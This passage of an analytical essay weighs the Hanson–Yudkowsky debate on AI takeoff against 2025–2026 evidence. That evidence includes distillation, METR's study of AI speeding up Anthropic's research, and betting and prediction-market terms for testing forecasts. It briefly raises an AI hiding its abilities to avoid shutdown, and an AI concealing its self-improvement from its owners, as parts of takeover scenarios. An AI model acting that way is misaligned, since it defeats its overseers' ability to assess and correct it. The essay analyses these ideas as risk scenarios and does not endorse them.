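Christiano still sided with Yudkowsky on this point, because labs mostly train their new models from scratch and don't build on each other's weights. Other critics objected that merging only works between models with a common starting point. The units inside a network have no fixed order, so unit 12 in one network may have the same function as unit 407 in another, and averaging two separately trained networks usually produces one that doesn't work. Yudkowsky's story about the apple was pretty accurate at the level of weights.

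But AIs can also learn from each other's writing through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The two models don't need the same architecture or starting point, because the knowledge passes between them as ordinary text. The Next Web reported that in September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the Chinese companies have narrowed the gap. It also cited two people familiar with Chinese developers, who said distillation was one factor among several.

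Because developers can train one model on another's outputs, a technique called distillation, Hanson's forecast about AI systems sharing content has held up better than Yudkowsky's. However, Hanson pictured owners trading content with each other, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors. Distillation also helps followers more than leaders, because a student model can acquire much of its teacher's knowledge, but its developer needs another source of improvement to get ahead.

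### Sharing improvements

Yudkowsky expected the same barrier to stop design improvements from spreading. He argued that an AI could change its own source code much more easily than it could sell the change to another AI running on different code. By 2011 he had conceded that chess programs benefited from each other's techniques, but he kept his overall position. 1a3orn considered that position pretty clearly wrong, because a better transformer would help with speech recognition, images and language.

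Companies do have a reason to keep such improvements secret. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's research in 2026, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers." If the designs were as incompatible as Yudkowsky expected, much of this information would be useless to competitors. Hanson was right that improvements would transfer, but companies can keep them local for as long as they keep them secret.

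### How far ahead the leaders are

So far secrecy has not produced a long lead. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on its index of general capability, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra led in mathematics but not in software engineering. On another index, from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in late October and Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in November. The best models that anyone can download come from Chinese companies and are some months behind.

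Public rankings leave out the strongest models, which companies use only internally, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford stresses in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. One company could therefore have a larger lead than anyone outside knows. Still, several companies seem to have similar abilities, as Hanson's view predicts. Yudkowsky's view allows this until somebody finds the decisive insight, so it is only moderate evidence against him.

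### How lumpy progress is

Whether one insight could be decisive depends on how lumpy progress is. Suppose a lab makes a secret improvement worth *k* times as much compute, while its rivals' algorithms get *g* times more efficient every year. The rivals need

t = ln k / ln g

years to catch up. With Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate, *g* is 6.

For small improvements, *t* is tiny. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, or about 4.4% per improvement on average. Each would be worth roughly nine days of lead. METR estimated that people had put in about 16 hours of work per one-percent speed-up, mostly on ideas that failed. This is close to Hanson's picture of technology. But the speedrun began with a transformer, so its record leaves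 out the jump to transformers. A 91-fold gain would be worth two and a half years if a lab could keep it secret, but Google published the transformer.

After the debate, Hanson continued to argue, in his posts and in a 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, that innovation has mostly come in small lumps and that AI research doesn't look like an exception. Part of his evidence was that academic citations vary from paper to paper in much the same way in every field. He asked people who expected AI to be lumpier to build a dataset of past innovations and find out what correlates with large lumps.

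That is a reasonable request, and the formula suggests that such a dataset should include the size of each jump and the time competitors took to match it. Citations are a poor substitute because they measure how much attention a paper gets. A paper with ten times the average number of citations may have made AI 1% better or ten times better.

In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), Hanson argued that FOOM needs several unlikely things to happen together. An AI assigned to improve itself has to find a much better method than anyone else's. The method has to work across a very wide range of tasks and keep working as the AI grows by orders of magnitude. The AI's owners have to fail to notice in time, and the AI has to turn from a tool into an agent with goals very different from the ones they intended.

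The weak point is whether these conditions are independent. If they are, five conditions with a 20% chance each have a joint probability of 0.03%. But a method that makes an AI better at research in general would probably also make it better at many other things, including hiding what it is doing. If the first condition has a 20% chance and each of the others has a 60% chance once the earlier ones hold, the joint probability is 2.6%, about eighty times higher. Since 2023, one part of the scenario has also stopped being improbable, because developers now assign AI to improve AI every day. Hanson's list still shows what has to go wrong, but it doesn't justify a tiny probability.

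### AI that speeds up AI research

METR's study of Anthropic is the most detailed public attempt to measure how much this helps. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

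METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an internal index built from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

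Outsiders can't check much of this because of the redactions, but it still surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

A doubling of overall progress would mean that Anthropic's researchers have sped up by much more than a factor of two, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to make up the difference. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about overall progress. Discovering better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of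 labor, so labor must become 4 to 9 times as productive. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises the figure to perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of this is due to AI. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

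(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If both inputs grow by the same factor, compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. METR is confident about training compute, but that doesn't settle the question, because the compute used for experiments is a separate quantity. If Tadepalli is right, much of the self-improvement loop depends on the chip market, as Hanson would expect, and a self-improving AI could not complete it alone.

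A large speed-up is also possible without an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps: better models supply more research labor, the labor adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. Davidson thinks the METR results strongly support an early date for full automation of AI research, but only moderately support an intelligence explosion afterwards. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a lack of compute would make extra labor useless. A lack of compute could still limit progress later, especially if the best algorithms only show their value at larger scales.

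An accelerating loop may still be slower than FOOM. Suppose a lab's AI takes six months to double in some measure of capability, and each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. Ten doublings would take about 27 months, compared with five years at a steady pace. That would be an enormous change, but Yudkowsky was talking about weeks or hours. Progress that fast would require each doubling to be much faster than the last, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

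Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI speeds up its own research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment. But in an interview that The News International reported on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. AI's role may have grown in the intervening weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term for any help from AI.

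Both men's views allow AI to speed up AI research. Hanson began the debate with a company whose tools improve its tools, and he expected AIs and the economy around them to improve together. Yudkowsky's view, unlike Hanson's, predicts that the gains will stay within one project and move it far ahead of the rest. Doubling one lab's pace could do this. If its rivals continued at the old rate, its lead would grow by a year's worth of progress every year. But in the same month that Google said AI had not significantly sped up its work, its Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, ahead of Anthropic and all other rivals. Either METR's estimate is too high, or Google kept up by spending more on compute and people. In either case, Anthropic's head start in using AI for research had not yet given it a lead that rivals could not overcome.

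## Hanson's bets on AI and his case for prediction markets

Loosely worded predictions make the 2008 debate hard to score. Hanson had already spent twenty years promoting bets as a remedy for such predictions. In *Idea Futures* (1996), he dates the idea to the fall of 1988, and he later helped design some of the first prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens.

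### Why bet?

Hanson (1990) complained in *Could Gambling Save Science* that universities reward academics more for telling a good story than for being right. Someone who makes a bold claim and turns out to be wrong usually loses very little. In a bet, both sides have to agree on wording that a third person could judge, and anyone who exaggerates their confidence should expect to lose money.

Hanson found a precedent from about 1651, when outsider physicians challenged the medical schools to a wager of 300 florins. The two sides would divide several hundred sick people by lot, each treat half, and count the funerals.

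A market adds a public price. Suppose a bank sells pairs of coupons for $10, one paying $10 if it rains on Monday and the other paying $10 if it doesn't, so the bank takes no risk. If people trade the rain coupon at $3.20, the price can be read as a 32% chance of rain. Anyone who knows something the others don't can profit by trading. Each trade moves the price, so the price comes to reflect the knowledge of people who may never speak to each other.

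Hanson asked people to bet on an idea only if they insisted that others agree with it, not if they were just offering it as interesting. Yudkowsky was raising money based on his view, so he was surely insisting that others agree.

There is decent evidence that markets pool information well. Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) cites internal markets at Hewlett-Packard that beat official sales forecasts six times out of eight, and election markets that were closer to the result than major polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. But sales and election results are known by a set date. Nobody has comparable evidence about questions like FOOM, which may stay open for decades.

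### The market scoring rule

Obscure questions attract few traders, and someone who wants to bet may find nobody to take the other side. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) proposed to fix this with scoring rules, formulas that set a forecaster's payment based on the probability he gave to the actual outcome. In his version, the market always displays one forecast, and anyone may replace it. Each person receives the score of his forecast minus the score of the one he replaced. The sponsor pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last, no matter how many people trade.

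Yiling Chen and David Pennock later rewrote the rule as a cost function, according to Agrawal, Delage and colleagues (2009), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design*. The version in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) is

C = b · ln(Σ exp(q_i/b)).

Here q_i is the number of shares that traders hold in outcome i, and each share pays $1 if that outcome happens. The sponsor chooses b, and a larger b means that it takes more money to move the price. A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The current price of outcome i is

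p_i = exp(q_i/b) / Σ exp(q_j/b),

so the prices always add up to 1.

If b = 100 and no shares have been sold in either of two outcomes, yes and no, both prices are 50%. A trader who wants to move "yes" to 80% has to buy 100 × ln 4, or about 139 shares, and pays 100 × ln 2.5, or about $92. He makes $47 if the answer is yes and loses the $92 if it is no.

Someone who thinks the probability is 80% expects to make about $19 on this trade. Someone who thinks it is 60% but still pushes the price to 80% expects to lose about $8. They would do best by stopping at 60%, for an expected gain of $2. Traders therefore expect to earn the most by moving the price to the probability they believe, at least if they don't mind risk and aren't planning to mislead others and trade again. The sponsor can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or about $69. With n outcomes and no shares sold at the start, the limit is b × ln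 n.

A sponsor in 2008 could have opened a market on FOOM for less than a hundred dollars. It would have been harder to specify what counted as FOOM and when the market would close.

### The 2014 offers

Hanson also bet his own money. In 2014 many people were saying that computers would soon take over far more jobs than before. In *AI Boom Bet Offers* (2014), Hanson reasoned that this should greatly increase demand for software, and therefore for the hardware that runs it. He offered bets against four changes in the United States by 2025:

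| Change | Earlier figures | Odds | Takers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and electronics hardware rises above 5% of the economy | 2.3% in 1997, 1.7% in 2003, 1.58% in 2008, 1.56% in 2012 | 20-1 | One Twitter user, for $50 |
| Labor's share of income falls below 40% | 64%, falling to 58% over the previous decade | 12-1 | Chris Hallquist, $100 against Hanson's $1,200 |
| Computer science and engineering exceed 15% of college majors | 6.5% in 1970, 9.7% in 1980, 9.6% in 1990, 9.4% in 2000, 7.9% in 2010 | 8-1 | None listed |
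| Computer science majors exceed 200,000 | 2,400 in 1970, 15,000 in 1980, 25,000 in 1990, 44,000 in 2000, 59,000 in 2003, 43,000 in 2010 | 10-1 | None listed |

Another Twitter user was even more confident than Hanson, and offered the hardware bet at 30-1.

On January 1, 2025, Hanson added a note saying, "I've won the bet, but Chris Hallquist is nowhere to be found." He gave no final figures, but labor's share of income was still above half. To reach 40%, it would have had to fall three times as fast as it had over the previous decade, a decline Hanson had already called a clear break from earlier trends.

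The hardware bet is a poor measure of an AI boom. Hanson argued that people would buy more hardware, but the bet concerned hardware's share of the economy. If companies buy ten times as much computing power at a tenth of the unit price, that share doesn't change. The figures he quoted also seem to cover what manufacturers produce in the United States, but factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips. Buildings and power plants for data centers count as other industries.

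The other side would probably still have lost with a better measure, though. Five percent of the American economy in 2024 was about $1.5 trillion, several times what the largest technology companies invested that year. Much of the data-center boom came after the deadline.

Hanson's win is only weak evidence that he forecasts better than his rivals. At 20-1, he breaks even if the chance of losing is 1 in 21, or 4.8%. If a rival had put that chance at 30%, the win would favor Hanson by 0.952/0.70, or about 1.4 to 1, while a loss would have favored the rival by more than 6 to 1. Hanson would need about eight such wins on unrelated questions to reach odds of 10 to 1, and his four offers were all about the same wave of automation.

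Hanson's win is even weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who had named no date and whose FOOM scenario doesn't require AI to show up in economic statistics beforehand. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes two of his reasons why it might not: regulators may block useful systems such as self-driving cars, and an AI that expects people to shut it down may hide its abilities until it no longer has to. Someone with these views could have agreed with Hanson on all four bets he offered. People who expected mass automation within ten years should have bet against him, and the result was a small but real defeat for them.

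### General-purpose technologies

Hanson (2025), in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, makes a broader forecast that AI will take decades to have a large effect. The first GPT in the title stands for "general purpose technology," economists' term for inventions such as steam, electricity and personal computers. Each of these took decades to have a large effect because businesses had to reorganize their work and build other things to go with it. Hanson meant effects large enough to notice in economic growth or in the share of people who work, and he knew that millions of people were already paying for chatbots.

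Hanson wrote that he wasn't following the technical details closely and didn't need to. He had taken the same attitude when he estimated that human-level AI was centuries away, and it served him badly. The economic history is better evidence than the survey he used for that estimate, but steam engines couldn't help anyone redesign a factory, and AI may be able to. When a reader suggested that AI could do much of the reorganizing itself, Hanson replied that AIs "aren't remotely up to the task" and wouldn't be soon. His forecast depends more on this answer than on the history, and progress in AI could make the answer out of date.

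AI companies' sales have grown faster than one would expect from the history of electricity. According to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, OpenAI's revenue grew by around 200–300% in 2025 and Anthropic's by around 800%, at a size where software companies' growth normally slows. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra scored her forecasts for 2025 and found she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. But $100 billion a year is only about a third of 1% of a $30 trillion economy, so revenue can grow very quickly for years before it contradicts Hanson.

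Another reader proposed a wager on unemployment or AI's economic impact at the end of the decade. Hanson said he would bet "that they won't go far out of the usual ranges." He gave no odds and didn't define "far," so the offer doesn't yet meet his own standards for a bet.

In August 2026 five other people wrote down the kind of terms it would need. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is a bet on whether American output per person, after inflation, will rise by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on yes. Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 on no, so the yes side breaks even on average if the probability of such growth is 20%. Growth counts only from the previous peak, because otherwise a rebound from a deep recession might qualify. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics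 someday count AIs.

This is a much better test of Hanson's forecast than the bets he offered in 2014. It still can't settle his argument with Yudkowsky, because output could jump by 15% whether one project captured the gains or thousands of companies shared them.

### Betting on catastrophe

Hanson noticed in 1990 that some bets aren't worth winning. He doubted that many people would bet on a nuclear war destroying most of civilization, or on technology soon making everyone "too rich to care about money." Bets on FOOM have the same problem, because it could kill everyone, leaving nobody to collect, or make everyone so rich that the winnings would hardly matter.

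The economist Bryan Caplan's answer is to pay the pessimist first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky has to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030 (Caplan 2017, *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

Doubling in thirteen years is a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan said he thought of the bet mainly as one on interest rates. A bank loan would also go unrepaid if the world ended, so a pessimist who can borrow at less than 5.5% after inflation should go to a bank, whatever probability he gives to doom. His decision to take Caplan's money instead is therefore very weak evidence of that probability. Yudkowsky gave another motive, half in jest. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky wanted that record on the side of human survival.

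Two later bets had steeper terms. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 for $500 in 2030. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, a bettor who put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million described paying €10,000 in 2024 for twice that amount, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028. Colbourn is in effect borrowing at around 20% a year above inflation, which makes these bets stronger signals of sincerity. He had the €10,000 sent to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, which shows that a pessimist can use the advance to try to prevent the disaster. He has offered to bet much more, but has struggled to find a way to guarantee that he would pay.

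Caplan says that anyone who took AI doom seriously would borrow massively to enjoy the final years, and that he has never met a believer who was doing so. But someone who thinks doom is 50% likely also thinks there is a 50% chance of having to repay everything, and may have better things to do with the remaining time than enjoy luxuries.

Another solution is to bet on something less than extinction. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, $5,000 if world output reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half of it by the end of 2044. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000. Quadrupling in twenty years would take growth of about 7% a year, while at the recent pace output would grow by about 75% over the same period. Karnofsky can win whether AI turns out well or badly, and in most of the cases where he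 wins, somebody will be around to pay him, though he would still collect nothing if everyone died.

### Finding something to disagree about

A bet also needs two people who expect different things before the deadline. Christiano, who took up much of Hanson's side of the argument, offered in 2021 to bet with Yudkowsky on any quantity. His central prediction was that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. This is precise, but by the time anyone can check it, the AI revolution will be well underway.

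Yudkowsky feared that the search for earlier bets would fail. In a conversation with Christiano and Cotra, he imagined pointing to a trend, such as the shrinking time AI takes to go from human level to superhuman. Christiano would offer to bet that the trend would continue, Yudkowsky would object that this was his own prediction, and they would have nothing to bet on. Cotra suggested betting on how many of a chosen set of benchmarks would jump above their trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but doubted that they could agree on the terms. He also said that developers tune their systems to do well on benchmarks, so those trends tend to hold even if something more important is changing.

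They did find one question to bet on, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 16% or more. Christiano first said less than 4%, then looked up the problems and medal cutoffs and raised his figure to 8%, according to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Christiano recorded the forecasts in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would gain one bit of "epistemic credit" if he won, because his probability was twice as high as Christiano's and the credit followed the logarithmic measure of surprise. By the same measure, Christiano would have gained only 0.13 bits if no AI had won gold.

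Yudkowsky won the bet. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on that year's Olympiad problems under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet, as Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The two men had stated the deadline inconsistently, at different times giving it as the end of 2025 or requiring an AI built before the Olympiad, but OpenAI's result seems to meet both versions.

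Christiano's other forecast, a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, shows how much wording can matter. He had written a rule for deciding in advance which problem was hardest, and in 2024 it picked problem 3. Google DeepMind's systems failed to solve that problem, but they did solve problem 6, which only five contestants managed.

The gold medal is good evidence that Yudkowsky had a better sense of how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, and it partly makes up for his losing bet on AlphaGo. Christiano had said in advance that losing the bet on the medal might raise his own probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But the result doesn't favor a local FOOM, because Google DeepMind announced the same score two days after OpenAI did, and world output didn't jump.

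### Waiting to be paid

Even a well-worded bet may not be worth making if it takes ten years to pay. The trader in the earlier example put up $92 and expected to make $19. If he could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, he would give up about $58 by locking up the money for a decade, so he would not make the bet and the price would stay wrong.

Hanson answered in 1990 that the bank should hold the stakes in stocks or some other investment, so that bettors keep earning a normal return. They could also sell early, just as a fifty-year-old can buy a forty-year bond without planning to hold it to maturity. He admitted that this works less well for questions that take a very long time to settle. Less news arrives each year, so there is less to gain from being right, and a wealthy trader might hold the price at the wrong level until the others give up.

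Private bettors usually trust each other to pay. The bettors on explosive growth adjust the stakes for inflation and rely on their reputations instead of setting money aside. Hanson's experience with Hallquist shows the risk. But if he had locked up his $1,200 in cash for ten years, he would have given up about $750 in returns at 5% a year to secure a win of $100.
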